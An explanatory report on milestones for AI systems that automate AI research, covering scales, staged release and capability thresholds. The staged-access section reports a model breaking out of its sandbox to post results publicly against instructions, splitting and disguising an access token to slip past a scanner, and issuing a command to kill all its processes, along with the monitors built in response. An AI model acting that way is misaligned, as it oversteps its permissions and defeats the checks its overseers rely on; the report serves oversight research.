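# Graded capability milestones for AI systems that approach human AI researchers

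## What does it mean for an AI system to match a human AI researcher?

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. Staff at the companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now hand much of their coding and some of their experiments to the models. Some of these companies want to go much further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target date for an automated AI researcher.

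Graded capability milestones describe the levels an AI system might pass through on the way to matching human AI researchers, from a tool that completes lines of code to a system that designs its own successor. Some milestones only help people track progress, while others require action, such as stronger security, once a system reaches them. AI systems are taking over research work gradually and unevenly, so no single event marks the point at which they match human researchers. Anyone who writes a milestone therefore has to define "match", and the definition depends first on what researchers do.

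### The work of an AI researcher

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), published by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, draws on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days. Owen sorted their answers into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Epoch AI's more recent *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a similar list, with more than sixty tasks grouped under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

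Work on variants of sparse attention is an example of an ordinary research project. One interviewee quoted in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) spent at least a month on it. Attention is the part of a language model that compares each word of a text with the other words, and the computation it needs grows steeply as texts get longer. Sparse attention needs less computation because it makes only some of these comparisons.

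In such a project, the researcher might first decide to spend the next month reducing the computation that long texts require rather than, say, improving training data, and read what others have tried. She then chooses which comparisons to drop, which model to test the idea on, and what result would count as success. She writes the new attention code into an existing model and debugs it. One of Owen's interviewees expected five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method, and another said the hardest bugs produce wrong numbers without raising an error. She submits training jobs to a shared cluster of processors and watches the logs for crashes. When the results come in, the model is faster but a little worse at answering questions about long documents, and she has to work out whether the fault lies in the idea, the code or the test. Depending on the answer, she may have to start over.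 Finally, she explains what she found to colleagues, who decide whether the change goes into the next large model.

Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses matter enormously to a project, but their descriptions suggest that these take little time, while coding and debugging take a lot. An AI system that took over the coding could therefore do most of the hours of work while humans still made the decisions that determine whether that work is worth doing. The interviewees also disagreed about how much time automation would save. When Owen asked about a system that could implement sparse attention unaided, one researcher thought it would automate 60 per cent of their time, while another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

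### What could count as a match

Whether a model matches a human researcher at some part of this work depends on which human is meant. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction and can finish clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled person several days. An intern is a much lower standard than the field's top researchers. A system could match thousands of competent engineers without matching any of those researchers. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits".

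The choice of task matters as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes an exercise that the company repeats with every new Claude model, in which the model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speed-up of about 52-fold in April 2026. But this exercise fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the results were less clear when Anthropic tested judgement. Its staff took 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had gone off on a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's move 64 per cent of the time. On another 127 moments, where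 the human's move had been a strong one, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Both sets of moments came from the same staff, so whether the models or the researchers seem better depends on which moments are compared.

Reliability is another difficulty. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code) to try out a method, and being told that the method failed. The person would not know whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. If they had to redo the work to find out, the agent would have saved them no work. Reliability also matters when interpreting the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks. When Favaro and Clark write that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, they mean that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. Whether that is reliable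 enough depends on how easily someone can spot the failures.

Comparisons between AI systems and human researchers also need to account for time and money. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems from the testing organisation METR, 2025 models did better than human experts when both had two hours but worse when both had longer. Owen's interviewees wondered whether companies would use scarce computing power for automated researchers when they could use it for experiments. An AI system that appears to match a human researcher may also have had human help. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

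A system can pass under one of these meanings and fail under another in the same piece of work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues showed this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, processors for experiments and web access. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

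The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and resolved every technical obstacle except one software bug, which the team had to patch. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But both papers failed as research, and the reviewers gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small and weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When the drafts repeatedly failed the agents' own automated reviews, the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

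Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. Another run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures, though stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues raise a more interesting doubt themselves, which is that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research of this kind. Favaro and Clark think fairly little of it does. In their account, new paradigms arrive years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If they are right, the test the agents passed matters more than the one they failed.

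### Automation, autonomy and acceleration

Much of the confusion about milestones comes from conflating automation, autonomy and acceleration. Automation concerns who does the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a matter of degree, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. Autonomy concerns who chooses the problem, corrects the course and decides when to stop. Acceleration is a change in the pace of progress, across the whole field or at one company, whoever does the work.

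Automation, autonomy and acceleration do not always occur together. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 while people still chose the goals, which is a great deal of automation with limited autonomy. The agents in the shadow evaluations worked for days with almost no help but made little progress on the two research questions, which is autonomy without acceleration. A researcher who directs ten agents at once may speed up her field considerably even if none of the agents ever chooses a problem, which would be acceleration with limited autonomy.

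Acceleration is the hardest of the three to infer from the others. Suppose that coding takes half of a project's time and an AI system cuts that time to zero. The project then finishes in half the time, and no further improvement in coding can shorten it. This is Amdahl's law, in which the parts that nobody has sped up limit the overall speedup. Anthropic has already met this limit, since people there cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

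Even careful writers conflate automation with acceleration. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI R&D in July 2025. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), defines automated AI R&D as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. Read strictly, that would exclude a system that did nine-tenths of the work without speeding it up. The difference matters for a safety rule because automation and autonomy reduce people's understanding of the work, while acceleration leaves them less time to respond.

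### The feedback argument

A company's progress depends partly on how much skilled work it can apply. If an AI system supplies some of that work, the company gets through more ideas in a year and finishes its next model sooner. That model is stronger, so it does more of the work and does it better, and the model after it arrives sooner still. The concern is that people still need time to test each model, find out what it can do and fix its problems. If this takes three months, they can finish it between models that come a year apart, but not between models that come every two months.

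In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The first steps towards one now look like ordinary engineering. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They write that many in the field believe AI will outdo all earlier technological revolutions because of this loop, in which AI helps to build better AI. Davidson adds that once one system works at the level of a top scientist, its owner can run thousands or millions of copies. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist described the dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

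Each step has a weakness. Copies of a researcher need processors to run on, and so do their experiments, so a shortage of computing power could slow the loop. Companies also need time to work new tools into their habits. Oversight could also improve. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap" between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and they identify factors that could narrow or widen it. Agents leave detailed logs, and people can monitor them continuously, which no human employee would accept. But agents also produce far more work to check per hour, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the familiarity that lets them notice errors. Laws and retraining programmes take years, and there is no obvious reason for them to speed up because models improve faster.

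### Why experts disagree, and why they expect surprise

The CSET workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Among those with strong views, one group expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that levels off. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds.

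In the most dramatic scenario, AI raises research productivity by perhaps 20 per cent at first, then multiplies it by 10, by 100 and by 1,000 as each bottleneck is removed. In a second, automation rises in the same way, but ideas become so hard to find that the extra effort does not compound, and capability levels off early. In a third, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up because AI automates coding and experiments but not new research programmes or the running of data centres, and people remain closely involved. In the fourth, an "expanding pie", every automated task reveals a new kind of contribution that only people can make, so progress may be very fast while humans remain central.

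The workshop found that evidence may not decide between these views, or not in time, because each camp can fit the other's best evidence into its own view. In 2025 models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take that as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed. When models automate more tasks, one side expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The other replies that those tasks were automated first because they were unusually easy to specify and check, so progress is getting closer to the point where it will stall. The shadow evaluations of 2026 can also be read both ways. A sceptic sees the predicted stall in them, whereas Favaro and Clark suggest that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire.

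This is also why the participants saw the subject as a source of strategic surprise. Companies use new models for their own research before the public sees them, and most of what outsiders know comes from what the companies choose to release. Tests exist for lower-level tasks such as coding, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for generating ideas or setting strategy, where signs of progress may appear only shortly before full automation. Research could therefore accelerate greatly inside a company with few visible effects until its products begin to affect the outside world. Participants differed widely on how likely that is, but the organisers report broad agreement that it is possible and that preparation should start now. The meeting was closed, so readers have only the organisers' account.

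Participants also disagreed about how severe the effects of the surprise would be. Some thought a system that could do AI research would be able to do almost anything else. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could change medicine or manufacturing, which would give governments some time to respond.

### Thresholds, triggers and safeguards

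Preparation of this kind usually means setting a rule with three parts. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rule requires action. The trigger is the observable finding that puts this requirement into effect, which can be a test score, a measured pace of progress, or a formal judgement by the people responsible. The safeguard is the protective measure required, such as tighter security, closer monitoring or a pause.

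OpenAI's handling of its Astra model gives an example of a threshold, a trigger and a safeguard for cyberattack capabilities. The threshold was the "critical" level in the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and the trigger was preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached it. As a safeguard, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI confined work on the model to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by moving to other models, so the total amount of computing in use barely fell.

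These restrictions applied to internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. This use matters most for AI research because a model can contribute to its successor before any customer has tried it, so a rule that takes effect only on release may come too late. Toner and colleagues note that several companies' safety frameworks, which they call nascent, already treat automated research as a trigger, and that the European Union's AI Act may not reach internal deployment outside the EU.

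## What do staged release and capability thresholds already offer?

Companies writing rules for automated research can draw on two older practices. In staged release, a developer expands access to a model gradually, watching what happens at each stage before going further. Capability thresholds tie safeguards to what a model can do. Both practices arose from the fear that outsiders would use a model to cause harm. Automated research is a different problem because the user is the developer.

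### GPT-2 in four sizes

The best-known staged release was of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, including fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI first published a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

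Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI could study how people used a weak version before it decided about a stronger one. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that, between releases, staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Staff divided possible abusers into people with few skills, competent programmers who might build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed ones. Some people were discussing misuse, but they seemed to understand little about the technology, and staff found no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues admit that state-backed groups are much harder to observe, so this reassuring result applies mainly to amateurs and small operators.

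Four outside research groups also studied the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on chosen texts) to write propaganda for four different ideologies. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

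By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2. That does not show that the delay helped, because the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also did not control the timing for long. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. One student, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Two other researchers did publish theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Other developers had released larger models before the last stage, but OpenAI finished the staged release anyway to give the field a complete test case.

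Much of the academic reaction was hostile. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that within a day or two there were complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. According to CSET, many researchers also felt the secrecy made the work harder to replicate and verify, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set a norm. MIT Technology Review quoted one of them, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, who called the staged release "a useful experiment".

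Hugh Zhang made a fuller case against withholding GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that society has to keep destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, out of people's hands, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. He put GPT-2 in the deceptive group and would have accepted at most a short delay in its release, with a fixed end date.

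Running the stages also raises practical problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside auditors may keep quiet about unflattering results for fear of losing their early access, and proposes a neutral board to choose who gets it. Models can also leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but its weights (the learned numbers, with which anyone can run the model) leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

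### Restricted access in 2026

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to a company statement quoted by the software blogger Simon Willison (2026). Under the programme announced in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, could use the model to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By late May they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work.

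Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that in June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to the preview, many of them in power, water, telecoms and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said a general release would have to wait for safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built.

Later that month Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* compares them. Claude Fable 5, the public product, has filters that detect requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these filters and is available only to selected partners. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic added three tiers of access to its most capable models. Security professionals can apply for these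 tiers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026. A limited set of organisations got it first, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. The 2026 stages gave different groups of people the same model with more or fewer restrictions, whereas each stage in 2019 made a different model available to everyone.

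This arrangement has drawbacks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argues that it centralises power, because one private company now has ways to break into almost every well-known piece of software, and that it centralises risk, because the model becomes more worth stealing. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that some critics suspect a marketing ploy. Canada's cybersecurity agency gained access in June, but keeping it depends on the goodwill of an American company.

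### When the user is the developer

Restrictions on customers do not cover internal deployment, where automated research happens. OpenAI's own staff had the full GPT-2 model throughout its nine-month staged release. One of the safeguards in Fable 5 does concern AI research. According to iTnews, when the system detects someone trying to build a competing frontier model, it becomes less useful to that person without telling them. This may slow automated research at rival companies, but it does not restrict Anthropic's own.

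A developer can, however, stage access among its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. At first OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored use. One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public AI research benchmark where the goal is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a new way of lowering the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made at each training step), which improved the result significantly.

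OpenAI had told the unreleased model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a vulnerability after an hour and made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several successive records cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model that another company was testing on the same benchmark, also used the method and credited the source.

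In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while the program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so controls that check one action at a time were a poor defence.

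After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session so that the user can inspect it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

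This is the closest example so far of staged release for automated research, and it exposed problems that the company's standard tests had missed. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, since OpenAI gave no counts and graded the severity itself. More fundamentally, OpenAI paused access because the model misbehaved, so it would have had no reason to pause a model that did most of the company's research while behaving perfectly. Companies also have more reason to resist internal restrictions than limits on public release, because internal restrictions slow their research unless staff can switch to other models, as they did when OpenAI confined Astra in August 2026.

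### If-then commitments

A capability threshold could apply even to a well-behaved model, because it depends on what the model can do. It takes the form of an if-then rule: if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place. For example, if a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to protect the weights from theft and stop the model from giving that help. A company can agree to such a rule without agreeing that the danger is close, since the rule requires little of the company until a model has the ability.

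Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework brought this form into company rules in 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in 2024. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that these policies covered abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy, among others. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others have joined since. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company can choose what to base its thresholds on, including model capabilities, estimates of risk and the safeguards already in place.

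METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy with blanks for a company to fill in, shows what such a rule looks like in full. It is meant for developers whose models are behind the best. A company starts with cheap tests. Suppose it sets a limit of 45 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8 per cent. While its models stay below this and the other limits, the company mostly has to keep testing and forecast when its models will reach those limits. Once a model reaches 45 per cent, the stricter half of the policy takes effect immediately, and the company has to check for three hazardous capabilities: help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberattack skills, and automated AI research.

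The company checks for a dangerous ability by choosing tasks that any model with that ability should manage, then trying hard to make its own model succeed, with extra training, better prompts and more tools. If the model still fails, it very likely lacks the ability. If the company cannot rule the ability out, it must put the safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can. It repeats the check at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) of the last one it checked.

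METR asks for different safeguards against weapons and against automated research:

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Enabling a non-expert to make or use a weapon, or helping experts make a far worse one | Automating frontier AI development so that it could outpace safety work |
| Security must stop theft by | Most cybercrime organisations and insiders | Leading state cyber groups, even in their top-priority operations |
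| Other safeguards must be ready before | External deployment | Internal deployment |
| The developer must have | Safeguards that deny malicious users meaningful help | A published plan for keeping alignment methods in step with capabilities, and a safety case |
| Example of a test | Non-experts try harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model | The model tries frontier machine-learning research tasks |

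A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the company has to argue that the model will not do things like sabotage safety research. It can argue that the model is incapable of this, that controls would stop it, or that the model is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend. The company has to make this case before its own staff use the model, so METR's rule covers a period that staged release does not cover. But METR cautions that the stricter half of its template may be inadequate for companies at the frontier, which are the closest to automating research.

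### Capability as a stand-in for risk

A risk threshold limits the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm, which a capability threshold does not specify. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in 10,000 per plant-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting how much a system may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

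They consider risk thresholds better in principle. A company that measures every danger in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can allocate its safety effort consistently, and one that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that the risk it faces is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Capabilities are easier to measure because a test can show whether a model gives correct laboratory instructions, while the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse those instructions, how competent those people are and how well prepared society is.

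Koessler and colleagues recommend setting capability thresholds based on acceptable risk. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it from then on. In 2024, companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely this was. The European Union's AI Act uses a rougher proxy, the amount of computation used in training, and applies extra duties above 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues accept this as a first filter for models that need a closer look, but would not base decisions about acceptable risk on it.

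The route to harm is much harder to trace for automated research than for biological weapons. With a biological weapon, the model gives instructions to a person, who makes the weapon and kills people with it. An AI system that does research may not hurt anyone directly, but it helps to build a successor, and the harm depends on what that successor can do and whether anyone can control it. A company therefore has to use the ability it measures today as a proxy for the risk from a model that does not yet exist.

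### Research automation has no distinct act

A weapons threshold refers to a definite act, because a person ultimately either can or cannot make the weapon. A model's help still comes in degrees, and METR's test compares how well people do with and without it. Research automation involves no such definite act. A system that writes most of a company's code, and then starts to run the experiments too, has done nothing that a rule would forbid, because each additional task is ordinary work that the company wants done.

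METR leaves the exact threshold for automated research blank. It describes the threshold generally as the ability to automate frontier development in a way that "could outpace safety and alignment measures", which compares the speed of development with the speed of safety work. Two companies could therefore use the same model in the same way, and only the one with the slower safety team would have crossed the threshold. Testing the model alone cannot detect that difference.

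METR's search for failures also becomes less informative as models improve. The agents in the shadow evaluations wrote papers that failed, but a company that tested only their engineering could not have ruled out automated research. To fill in METR's blank, the company would have to decide which parts of a researcher's job count and how much of each a model must be able to do unaided.

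## What levels of research automation have been proposed?

METR's template leaves a blank where a company should say how much research automation is too much. Several groups have published scales that could help fill it. These scales divide the automation of research at different points because they measure different things: the role people still play, the kind of human an AI system has to match, the cost of running the system, or its effect on the pace of research. A system can therefore be near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

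### Two precedents

The best-known automation scale is SAE J3016, a standard for cars from the engineering body SAE International. Its six levels differ in who is responsible for driving. At Levels 0 to 2, the person is the driver and must watch the road, even if the car steers and brakes. At Level 3, the car drives in certain conditions, but the person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car can reach a safe stop without anyone's help, but it drives only in certain conditions, such as within one city. Level 5 removes that restriction. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have since adapted these levels to AI agents.

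The comparison with cars is imperfect because choosing what to study is a large part of research. The driving standard does not count choosing a destination as driving, so even a Level 5 car does not decide where to go.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) separates how well a system performs from how independently it works. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can. The performance levels compare a system with skilled adults. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. The autonomy levels describe the system's role:

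- A tool automates minor parts of a task that a person fully controls.
- A consultant does substantial work when a person asks for it.
- A collaborator is an equal partner in setting goals and dividing tasks.
- An expert leads the work while a person guides it.
- An agent is fully autonomous.

Better performance makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose to use a very capable system as a tool.

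### Epoch AI's automation levels

Epoch AI lists sixty-odd research tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same scale for its own research and labels the levels AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work as before, in the same way |
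| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task meaningfully | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

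This scale measures only the human role. It does not compare the AI's performance with a person's, so a task could reach AL5 even if the AI did it worse than a person would. It also leaves out cost and any effect on the pace of progress. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on what counts as close direction. Epoch AI's researchers rated current models themselves and call their ratings "quite subjective".

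The top level, AL5, can be read in at least two ways. In Epoch AI's wording, a system that restarted crashed training runs without help would be at AL5 for that one task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives a more demanding version from Anthropic, in which the system finds a problem, decides how to address it, and builds, tests and deploys a solution without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic placed 26 per cent of its research work at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5.

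Other scales of the human role use the same numbers for different things. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for people in mathematics and machine learning, Level 4 is the highest. The researcher brings an idea and a plan, and the agent carries them out with occasional corrections. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which has a Level 5, a Level 4 system has to form its own hypotheses and subsidiary questions within a broad field that people have chosen. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, has five levels:

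- L1: people direct and carry out the work, and AI helps with single steps.
- L2: AI follows procedures that people have specified, and people handle the exceptions.
- L3: AI manages routine work and adapts as it goes, but people approve the consequential decisions.
- L4: AI plans, executes and revises its work independently, within objectives that people have set.
- L5: AI also identifies the objectives.

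"Level 4" therefore means little unless the writer names the scale.

Epoch AI's single number also combines doing the work with checking it. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) distinguishes who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who validates the results. At its L2, an AI system may run a long series of steps, but a person still decides whether to accept the results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates work, review and decision-making. It divides decision-making into direction-setting (choosing the questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving steps whose effects could be severe or hard to reverse, such as deploying a model).

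### Greenblatt's levels of labour acceleration

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, grades AI systems by how much more useful they make a company's employees for building more powerful AI. A "3x AI" makes them as useful as they would be if they worked three times as fast with only the AI publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt assumes the company can spend as much on running the AI as on salaries and has perhaps six months to adjust to the system. He excludes hardware research.

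Greenblatt proposes four levels. The first is the 3x AI, which he expected to seem about as clever as a weak junior engineer at Google, but to know far more, work much faster and make some very stupid mistakes. The second is the 10x AI, which would seem more like a median engineer at a top AI company. The third is top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TEDAI, which outperforms the best experts at virtually every task that people can do remotely, works at least twice as fast and costs no more than five times as much. The experts in this comparison have access only to AI from January 2023, because if they could defer to a modern system, the test would compare that system with itself. The fourth level is very generally superhuman AI, and Greenblatt thinks it is hard to predict anything about it.

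Tripling the labour does not triple the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt assumes that software accounts for two-fifths of progress, and that researchers lose some of their extra speed because they lack the computing power for more experiments. If Y is the labour acceleration and b is the share of the extra speed lost in this way, his estimate is:

overall pace = 3/5 + 2/5 × (1 + (Y − 1) × (1 − b))

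With Y = 3 and b = 0.25, AI progress is 1.6 times as fast as before. For 10x AIs, he estimates about 3.2 times, which implies that b has risen to about 0.39. This fits his view that computing power limits research more as labour speeds up. But he also thinks it reasonable to start from the square root of the labour acceleration, which would give only about 1.9 times for a 10x AI. The same level of capability could therefore speed up progress by very different amounts.

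Greenblatt prefers to measure labour because people who disagree about the importance of computing power can still agree that a system is a 3x AI. This measure is useful for discussing what a system can do, but less useful for METR's threshold, because whether development outpaces safety work depends on how fast development moves overall.

Greenblatt later wrote that he should have included a level for full automation of AI research, probably below TEDAI. A system might automate all AI research and still fall short of TEDAI because it is worse than people at something like vision.

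One reader objected that a fairly weak model could already count as a 2x AI under this definition. Companies use earlier models to produce training data and grade new models' answers, and without this help the current way of training reasoning models might not work at all, however fast employees worked. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do. The reader answered that a model poor at employees' usual tasks could then score below 2x, yet cause very rapid progress by mass-producing training environments. One suggested fix would count a system as 2x if it met the labour test or if overall progress became more than 1.5 times as fast.

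### Replacing the staff

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by the jobs AI can take over. An automated coder can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including deciding what to try, and so fully automates AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher, the next level up, outperforms the best human researcher by twice as much as that person outperforms a median colleague.

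The first milestone in *AI 2027* is a superhuman coder, an AI system that matches an AI company's best engineer while working much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The forecast of when such a system would arrive relied partly on extrapolating METR's time horizons, though Epoch AI points out that the tasks used to measure those horizons leave out much of what researchers do.

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence defines three milestones by how much output would fall if all the people disappeared and how much it would fall if all the machines did. In every major sector of the economy, output would still fall by 100 per cent without people, because machines such as combine harvesters need someone to run them.

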